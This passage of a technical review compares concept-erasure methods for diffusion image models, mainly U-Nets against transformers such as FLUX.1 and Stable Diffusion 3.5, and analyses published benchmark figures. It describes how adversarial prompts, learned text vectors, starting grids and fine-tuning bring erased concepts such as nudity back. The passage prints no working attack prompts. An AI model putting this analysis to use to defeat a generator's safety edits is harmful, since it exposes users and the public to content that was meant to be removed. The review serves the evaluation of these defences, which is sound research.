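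The same objection applies to every method that edits weights. Kumar and colleagues' overview of methods also lists ESD, MACE, UCE and EraseAnything as permanent. BLOCK is therefore more persistent than steering, but not more persistent than ordinary fine-tuning.

The claim is more convincing for a model that its developer has never released in unedited form, because a user would then have to rebuild the link between the text and the concept. BLOCK removes only that link. The transcoder's encoder still responds to "Van Gogh", and the denoising network still has the weights it used to produce images in his style. Kumar and colleagues did not test how hard it is to reconnect the two. Their robustness experiments change the prompts but not the edited weights.

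A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could steer only the requests that need it, or stop using a vector if it damages other images. To reverse a BLOCK edit, the company would have to keep the original decoder columns.

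## Whether erased concepts can return

BLOCK does not change the denoising network's weights, so a style it suppresses may return if something other than the painter's name causes the network to produce it.

### Suppressed or gone

Ordinary prompts can't show whether a concept is suppressed or gone. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model produces a coherent image even when the prompt is random letters. If a prompt for an erased concept produces an image without it, that shows only that this prompt no longer leads to the concept.

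Let $R(u)$ be the share of images that show the concept when the model receives input $u$, which may be a prompt, a text vector or a starting image. The concept is suppressed if $R(u)$ is low for prompts that name it. It is gone if, for every input, $R(u)$ is no higher than in a comparable model that was never trained on the concept. The edited model should also need as much retraining as that model to learn the concept.

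Training a comparison model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly search for inputs that bring the erased concept back. If they find one, the concept was probably only suppressed, but if they don't, a better search might still succeed.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) proposes that a concept counts as erased only if no likely starting noise leads the edited model to a high-quality image of it. The earlier methods it examined did not meet this strict criterion. However, even if such a starting noise exists, an ordinary user might never come across it among the enormous number of possible ones.

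### Seven methods on a U-Net

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods for erasing ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD and UCE, they included gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at producing the target. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model towards the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO and RECE search for inputs that revive the concept and erase those too.

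The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target. The learned vector is a text vector computed from example pictures. For the unfinished image, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 sampling steps and the edited model ran the rest.

| | Plain prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned vector | Unfinished image | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
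| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with plain prompts. RECE also withstands adversarial prompts, but a learned vector brings the erased concept back in more than half of the images. Testing with only one kind of input can therefore make a method seem much more robust than it is.

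Gradient ascent comes closest to removal, but it also does the most damage to unrelated concepts. A model that draws everything worse will also produce the target less often in these tests, so the low figures for gradient ascent don't prove that training specifically removed the target. The tests that start from unfinished images have a different weakness, because after 10 steps the grid may already contain the outline of the object, and the edited model only has to complete it. After 5 steps the grid provides less information, yet the target still appeared in 42.7% of images with UCE.

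Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models generated instead of the target. Models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector often produced one consistent substitute, whereas those edited with the two versions of ESD produced more varied images. They interpret consistency as a sign of removal, reasoning that the prompt still guides the model towards the old concept and the model generates the nearest thing it still can. They acknowledge that this test can fail, because a method that merely redirects the prompt may also produce a consistent substitute. UCE, for example, is designed to redirect the target to a chosen anchor.

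### Inputs other than words

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, focused on inputs that text-based erasure tends to overlook. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small added modules to withstand adversarial prompts. They then used an object detector to measure how often the erased class appeared.

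Some of the tests used learned vectors, and others started from a grid computed from a picture of the target, as image-editing software often does. These inputs were prepared with either the erased model, which requires access to its weights, or the original public model.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
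| Learned vector, from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned vector, from the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting grid and empty prompt, from the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting grid and empty prompt, from the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The unedited model scored 96.1% with plain prompts, so the last row shows almost no erasure. Receler's training made it robust to adversarial prompts but gave little protection against a starting grid. ESD and UCE change how the model responds to particular text, so they have little effect when the prompt is empty.

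Weng and colleagues conclude that these methods disrupt the connection between text and image without fully erasing the concept. The learned vectors are stronger evidence for this than the starting grids. A token's vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, too few to store a detailed picture, so the network must supply most of the airplane. The starting grid is as large as the compressed image and comes from a picture of an airplane, so even a model that had never learned the concept might reproduce some of it.

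The team's remedy is further evidence that much of what had returned depended on information in the grid. Partway through sampling, it puts fresh noise in the part of the grid that corresponds to the target. In the hardest test, this lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

M-ErasureBench doesn't cover any transformers. In principle, an MM-DiT has the same gap if the erasure method edits only the text encoder or a layer that processes text, because a starting grid passes through neither. The closest evidence comes from *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter, Gal and colleagues, CVPR Findings 2026). Its method for FLUX.1 dev adds a token to the attention layers, which draws attention away from the target's name and supplies a neutral concept instead. The paper also applies the method to inpainting, where the model fills in a masked part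 of an existing picture. In the paper's sample images, erasure was stronger when the mask covered more of the target. This fits the U-Net results, since a smaller mask leaves more of the target in the input.

### Adversarial prompts on transformers

Researchers have measured robustness in MM-DiTs mostly with adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring back an erased concept. Li and colleagues ran several sets of these prompts on FLUX.1, but only for nudity, because some of the attacks cannot produce prompts for anything else. The figures are NudeNet scores, and the first column repeats the test with ordinary prompts for comparison.

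| | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.359 | 0.435 | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| Negative prompting | 0.364 | 0.461 | 0.117 | 0.229 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.268 | 0.495 | 0.056 | 0.227 |
| STG | 0.248 | 0.482 | 0.148 | 0.234 |
| UCE | 0.167 | 0.415 | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| ESD | 0.239 | 0.127 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.044 | 0.212 | 0.020 | 0.130 |
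| Steering | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

UCE halves the score on ordinary prompts but lowers it by only 5% on Ring-A-Bell. ESD lowers it by 33% on ordinary prompts and 71% on Ring-A-Bell. A likely reason is that UCE changes the response to particular text vectors, which an adversarial prompt can avoid, whereas ESD trains the network's prediction and so also affects other prompts that produce the same content. Steering changes every prompt in the same way, so it doesn't depend on recognising the wording. Negative prompting, Safe Latent Diffusion and STG all score slightly above the unedited model on Ring-A-Bell. The differences are small, so the safest conclusion is that these methods gave no protection there.

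The two tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranked UCE and ESD differently for robustness, so the ranking can change even when the architecture stays the same. In Lu and colleagues' test, adversarial prompts brought the erased concept back more often with UCE than with ESD, as on FLUX.1. In Weng and colleagues' test, they did so more often with ESD.

Kumar and colleagues report success rates for Ring-A-Bell on two transformers. The "Remaining" columns show each method's rate as a percentage of the unedited model's rate.

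| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Remaining | FLUX.1 dev | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.08% | | 28.43% | |
| LocoEdit | 57.36% | 99% | 26.32% | 93% |
| UCE | 43.44% | 75% | 24.45% | 86% |
| BLOCK | 25.21% | 43% | 15.62% | 55% |

BLOCK had the lowest rate on both models. On FLUX.1 dev, most of the attack's success remained after UCE, which agrees with Li and colleagues. The other prompt sets gave similar results. With MMA-Diffusion, 61% of the original rate remained after BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 63% on FLUX.1 dev.

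### What a low success rate can mean

Ring-A-Bell succeeded only 28.43% of the time on unedited FLUX.1 dev. Kumar and colleagues note that the attack was designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose only text encoder is CLIP. Wording that CLIP associates strongly with a concept may be only weakly associated with it in FLUX's T5 encoder. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, also report that prompts built for CLIP transfer poorly to FLUX, and they attribute this to T5's sentence-level, context-dependent vectors.

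Suppose that a share $q$ of the adversarial prompts convey the concept to the generator at all, and that the generator draws it in a share $r$ of those cases. The success rate is then

$$s = q\,r .$$

As an invented example, an unedited model with $q = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$ has a rate of 27%. If erasure lowers $r$ to 0.6, the rate drops to 18%. This low rate understates the risk, because the model still draws the concept in 60% of the cases where the prompt gets through. Better prompts would raise $q$ and therefore the rate.

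Dividing by the unedited model's rate cancels $q$, provided that the same prompts get through to both models. By this measure, BLOCK protects FLUX.1 dev less well than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against Ring-A-Bell, even though FLUX's absolute rate is lower. The problem is even clearer in Li and colleagues' test with MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts scored only 0.075 on the unedited model, compared with 0.359 for ordinary prompts. A score of 0.016 after steering is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

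CLIP-based prompts work better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on FLUX, as expected given that FLUX gets only a summary vector from CLIP. But the mismatch between CLIP and T5 may not be the whole explanation. Even with ordinary prompts, Li and colleagues found about twice as much nudity in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as in FLUX.1, so the gap in attack success could simply reflect how readily each model produces such images.

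Lee and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a general failure of CLIP-based prompts. In their tests, the two Ring-A-Bell sets had success rates of 87% to 88% on unedited FLUX.1 dev, about three times the rate that Kumar and colleagues report. The two studies must have used considerably different prompt sets or definitions of success.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that researchers have not yet fully developed attacks designed for these newer models. The published rates are therefore best treated as a lower limit on how often an erased concept could return.

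### Fine-tuning an erased model

Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers including Jiang and colleagues restored erased concepts in FLUX by lightly retraining it.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also revive an erased concept unintentionally. For example, a user who trains a model on pictures of a product might find that an erased face has come back. Earlier studies, mostly on U-Nets such as Stable Diffusion, found that even small or seemingly unrelated datasets could have this effect.

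*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* reports a contrary finding in its supplementary material. When Schechter and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX models on other data, erased concepts did not reliably reappear, whether they had been erased with the paper's own method or with the baselines. If this holds up, erasure would survive such fine-tuning better in an MM-DiT than in a U-Net.

The only figures are for the paper's own method, tested on ten concepts including Batman, Yoda and a chain saw. The extra attention token, already trained on the original FLUX.1 dev, was attached without further training to versions of FLUX that had been fine-tuned with LoRA on celebrities, on characters such as Pokémon or on objects such as garbage trucks. The score, for which lower appears to be better, was 0.194, compared with 0.20 for the same categories without fine-tuning and 0.141 in the main experiment.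 Fine-tuning therefore made almost no difference.

In this design, the fine-tuning came before the erasure, so it could not have undone it. Developers worry about the reverse order, in which training after the erasure changes the erased weights. The result shows that an eraser trained on one version of FLUX still works on a slightly different version, which is useful but doesn't show whether an erased model relearns the concept. The supplement gives no figures for the baselines, and Schechter and colleagues left the experiment out of the main paper because the attack was less effective on FLUX.

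LoRA may also partly explain the stability. It changes few parameters compared with the 12 billion in FLUX.1 dev, and the same training could disturb a smaller U-Net more. A fair comparison would erase the same concepts from a U-Net and an MM-DiT with ESD, then fine-tune both on the same unrelated pictures until both models had learned the pictures equally well. Researchers could also compare the number of updates needed to bring back an erased object with the number needed to teach the model a similar object it had never seen. If the erased object took far fewer updates, the network must have retained part of it.

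## How much harder transformers are, by the published measurements

Several teams have adapted erasure methods designed for U-Nets to MM-DiTs and run them as baselines on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Comparing these results with those for U-Nets gives only a rough measure of how much harder erasure is in a transformer, because the teams adapted the methods differently.

### What the teams changed

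Kumar and colleagues describe their version of UCE as an edit to the key and value matrices in all cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 have no such layers, so the edit presumably changed the text projections of joint attention instead. It mapped each target concept to the empty prompt and preserved a sample of unrelated words. LocoEdit made the same kind of edit in only three layers.

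Lee and colleagues kept UCE's default settings, under which it probably edits the layers before the first block, judging by Sun and colleagues' use of the public code. For ESD and Concept Ablation, they trained only the text queries and keys that EraseAnything changes. This version of ESD can therefore change much less of the network than ESD-u does in a U-Net.

Li and colleagues chose UCE, ESD and Concept Ablation because these methods support FLUX.1, and they describe no further changes.

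### Nudity counts on the same prompts

Three papers count NudeNet detections in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. The MACE paper uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, Fan and colleagues use FLUX.1 dev, and Jiang and colleagues use Z-Image Turbo with their gate for text tokens. The percentages below, calculated from those counts, show how much each method reduced detections.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 dev | Z-Image Turbo |
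|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 58% | 16% | 41% |
| ESD-u | 83% | 48% | 44% |
| MACE | 85% | 58% | 69% |
| UCE | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 43% | 41% | |
| Concept Ablation | 13% increase | 43% | 49% |

ESD and MACE removed much less nudity from the transformers than from the U-Nets. UCE removed about as much from both, but did more damage to ordinary image generation in the transformers. On FLUX.1 dev, it raised FID from 21.32 to 30.71 and lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 30.87 to 24.56. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses a U-Net, no method lowered the CLIP score by more than about two points.

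The total overstates Forget-Me-Not's result on FLUX.1 dev because most of the reduction was in detections of armpits and bellies. Detections of breasts and genitals fell only from 199 to 162, or 19%, compared with 74% for UCE.

Kumar and colleagues report the same figures as Fan and colleagues for unedited FLUX.1 dev, UCE and EraseAnything, including FID to two decimal places, so these rows should count as one measurement, not a replication. Kumar and colleagues add a result for LocoEdit, which reduced detections by 45%, from 605 to 335, and raised FID to 26.68.

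### One team, both designs

The table above combines results from different teams, some of whom may have tuned the methods more carefully than others. Lee and colleagues tested three of the methods on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 dev, with the same prompts and detector. Their figures are the share of images generated from I2P prompts in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reduction | FLUX.1 dev | Reduction |
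|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 17.80% | | 4.49% | |
| UCE | 0.89% | 95% | 3.27% | 27% |
| ESD | 3.78% | 79% | 2.93% | 35% |
| Concept Ablation | 1.06% | 94% | 1.83% | 59% |

This comparison is the strongest evidence here that erasure is harder in the transformer. Before editing, FLUX.1 dev produced a quarter as much nudity as the U-Net, but after UCE it produced almost four times as much. False alarms by the detector are unlikely to explain the nudity still detected after UCE, because the best method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the detected rate to 0.45%.

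The differences between methods on FLUX.1 dev are less certain. If all 4,703 prompts gave one image each, 4.49% is about 211 images, and UCE and ESD left about 154 and 138. The 16-image gap between UCE and ESD could easily be chance. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the result of Lee and colleagues' own method varied from 2.04% to 3.33% on a subset of the prompts when only the random seed changed.

The edits on FLUX.1 dev may also have been too weak. UCE left the model's CLIP score on everyday captions almost the same (0.309, compared with 0.308 unedited), whereas it lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's score from 0.315 to 0.306. The nearly unchanged score on FLUX.1 dev may mean that the edit had little effect. However, on one family of adversarial prompts, Ring-A-Bell, ESD and Concept Ablation removed a larger share of nudity from FLUX.1 dev than from the U-Net.

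### Where papers disagree

Three papers tested the same methods on FLUX.1 dev with I2P prompts. The next table shows the reduction in nudity in each paper, again calculated from the published figures. For ESD and Concept Ablation, the first column uses the better of two variants.

| | Fan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71% | 27% | 1% |
| ESD | 48% | 35% | 56% |
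| Concept Ablation | 43% | 59% | 30% |

A different method performs best in each paper. UCE is the best of the three in the first paper and the worst in the other two. The first paper counts body parts, the second counts images and the third reports a NudeNet score. Counting non-explicit body parts such as armpits does not explain UCE's higher rank in the first paper, because UCE also reduced the explicit categories by 74% there.

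The strength and placement of the edit are more likely causes. UCE's 71% came with a loss of six CLIP points and its 27% with no loss, so the two results could reflect a single tradeoff in which stronger edits erase more but make the images worse. In Zhou and colleagues' test, however, UCE removed nearly as much nudity with little loss, which doesn't fit that tradeoff, so the placement of the edit probably matters too.

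The results also depend on the choice of prompts. In the tests by Li and colleagues, UCE halved the NudeNet score on their own prompts but hardly changed the score on I2P, where many prompts imply nudity without naming it.

U-Net results vary just as much. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE's 95% reduction in Lee and colleagues' test is well above the figures in its original paper and the MACE paper. Concept Ablation failed to reduce nudity in the MACE paper but removed nearly all of it in Lee and colleagues' test. That test used the same nine target terms for every baseline, which may account for part of the difference. MACE's results for celebrities also differ between its own paper and Sun and colleagues' comparison.

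### Other concepts

Nudity may be an unusually hard target because it does not depend on a name. On FLUX.1, Li and colleagues found that the transplanted methods removed most of the likeness of five celebrities. The face detector's score fell from 0.613 to 0.059 with ESD (a 90% reduction), 0.117 with UCE (81%) and 0.192 with Concept Ablation (69%).

On concrete things such as soccer, the older methods ESD-u and UCE erased the target about as well as EraseAnything++, Fan and colleagues' own method for transformers, but they preserved other concepts less well. Fan and colleagues report CLIP scores for the erased concept of 12.8 with ESD-u and 12.4 with both UCE and EraseAnything++. For other concepts, the scores were 24.7 with ESD-u, 19.6 with UCE and 26.9 with EraseAnything++. For abstract concepts such as artistic styles, UCE scored 20.4 on the erased concepts and only 18.0 on those it should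 have kept.

### Correcting for the starting point

Unlearning accuracy includes failures that occur without any edit, so it has to be corrected for the unedited model's score. Let $b$ be the share of unedited images in which the classifier recognises the concept, and $u$ the unlearning accuracy after the edit. The share of the concept that the edit removed is then

$$1 - \frac{1-u}{b}.$$

The "share removed" columns in the table were calculated by applying this formula to the results of Kumar and colleagues, and do not appear in their paper. Infinity-8B, the larger version of Infinity-2B, is a transformer with a T5-type encoder, but text enters it through cross-attention.

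| | Style unlearning accuracy, before and after | Share removed | Object unlearning accuracy, before and after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, LocoEdit | 37.9% to 41.5% | 6% | 5.7% to 37.9% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, UCE | 37.9% to 61.8% | 38% | 5.7% to 84.5% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 dev, LocoEdit | 68.2% to 66.5% | None | 4.7% to 35.8% | 33% |
| FLUX.1 dev, UCE | 68.2% to 67.4% | None | 4.7% to 87.5% | 87% |
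| Infinity-8B, LocoEdit | 36.8% to 80.1% | 68% | 3.6% to 88.7% | 88% |
| Infinity-8B, UCE | 36.8% to 76.8% | 63% | 3.6% to 75.4% | 74% |

On FLUX.1 dev, neither method measurably removed any style, despite scores of 66% and 67%. UCE still damaged the images, lowering object recognition in the same test from 95.3% to 76.6%. When the targets were objects, UCE removed 87%.

Even the corrected style figures are imprecise. LLaVA had to choose one of ten styles for every image, so if its answers were spread evenly after complete removal, unlearning accuracy would be about 90%. That leaves only 22 points on FLUX.1 dev between removing nothing and removing everything. Some of the styles also overlap, so an image in Picasso's style that LLaVA labels as Cubism counts as a successful erasure.

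Infinity-8B helps separate the effect of joint attention, which it lacks, from that of a T5-type encoder. LocoEdit removed 88% of objects from Infinity-8B but only about a third from the two MM-DiTs, so having a transformer and a T5-type encoder does not by itself prevent LocoEdit from working. DeepFloyd's collapse after a similar edit had suggested that T5 might. The LocoEdit results fit the idea that joint attention is the obstacle, but UCE removed more objects from the MM-DiTs than from Infinity-8B. LocoEdit's layers also came from a different search in the MM-DiTs, which may have picked the wrong ones. And on Infinity-8B, LocoEdit reduced recognition of other objects from 96.4% to 70.5%, so part of its apparent success there is general damage.

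Kumar and colleagues also tested five other methods developed on U-Nets on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large: SAeUron, AGE, ConceptPrune, GLoCE and AdaVD. With the same correction, these removed between 55% and 62% of objects. EraseAnything, which was built for transformers, removed 63%. If a mismatch with the architecture were the main problem, EraseAnything should have had a clearer lead.

### The same benchmark on a U-Net

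Lee and colleagues also reproduce results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from UnlearnCanvas, the source of these style and object tasks. On that model, UCE reached an unlearning accuracy of 94.3% for objects, but the classifier recognised only 39.4% of the other objects. On FLUX.1 dev, UCE's unlearning accuracy was 87.5%, and LLaVA still recognised 82.3% of the other objects. On this evidence, erasing objects with UCE worked better overall in the transformer.

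When used to erase styles, UCE scored 98.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net, but removed nothing measurable from FLUX.1 dev, a transformer. The comparison is unfair because the U-Net had been specially trained on those styles.

The benchmark's developers applied stylised effects to photographs, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. Kumar and colleagues say in their main text that the style classifier was trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in their appendix they say, as do Lee and colleagues, that it was trained on the stylised photographs. Many of the style labels, such as "Magic Cube" and "Liquid Dreams", have a definite meaning only within the collection, so FLUX.1 dev has no basis for producing the intended style from a label like "Magic Cube".

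This probably explains much of the style classifier's failure on the two newer MM-DiT models, where it identified the style in only 2% to 4% of images. Guessing among the roughly 50 styles would give 2%. The benchmark's object classifier still works, with an accuracy of 93.6% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 90.6% on FLUX.1 dev, because objects such as dogs look much the same in any model's pictures.

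### What else differs between the models

Differences in training data, such as fuller captions or fewer explicit pictures, affect how often a model produces a concept before erasure and how hard the concept is to erase, in any architecture. For example, if a model was trained on few explicit pictures, the nudity it still produces may come from unusual prompts that an edit to a few words does not affect.

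Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. EraseAnything reduced nudity on FLUX.1 dev by 67% in the paper by Fan and colleagues, who include some of its original developers, and by 41% when Lee and colleagues ran it. Uneven tuning hurts methods transplanted from U-Nets the most, because they appear in transformer papers only as baselines, and nobody involved has a strong reason to find their best settings. On U-Nets, each method has at least one paper in which its own developers tuned it.

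The choice of detector can also change the ranking. Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model rate the safety of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the Ring-A-Bell prompts. TraSCE ranked fifth out of 13 by NudeNet and eighth by the vision-language model. Lee and colleagues did not repeat this check on FLUX.1 dev.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner test would train eight generators of equal size, covering every combination of cross-attention or joint attention, CLIP or T5, and two training sets, so that models differing in only one respect could be compared. Esser and colleagues have already trained transformers with both kinds of attention, so the comparison is feasible at a modest scale. Adding U-Nets of the same size would show whether the convolutional design itself matters.

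The researchers would then erase the same concepts from every model. Each method should get the same number of tuning runs on each model, and the results should form a curve of erasure against damage instead of a single point. Let $R$ be the share of the concept that remains at a fixed level of damage, after correction for the starting point. With T5 and the training data held constant, the effect of joint attention is

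$$R(\text{joint}, \text{T5}) - R(\text{cross}, \text{T5}),$$

and the same difference with CLIP shows whether the effect depends on the encoder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that erasure leaves 10% of a concept with cross-attention and CLIP, 25% with cross-attention and T5, 12% with joint attention and CLIP, and 45% with joint attention and T5. Joint attention would then add 2 points with CLIP but 20 with T5. Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with FLUX.1 dev would show only the total 35-point difference, and a researcher could wrongly attribute all of it to joint attention.

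Researchers could use less compute by starting from existing models. They could fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the stylised pictures from UnlearnCanvas until the benchmark's classifier recognised the styles equally often in both models' outputs. This would give the models the same starting point and the same training pictures for the target, and would make the classifier usable again. The models' encoders and sizes would still differ, but running Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without T5 would show how much of the remaining gap comes from that encoder.
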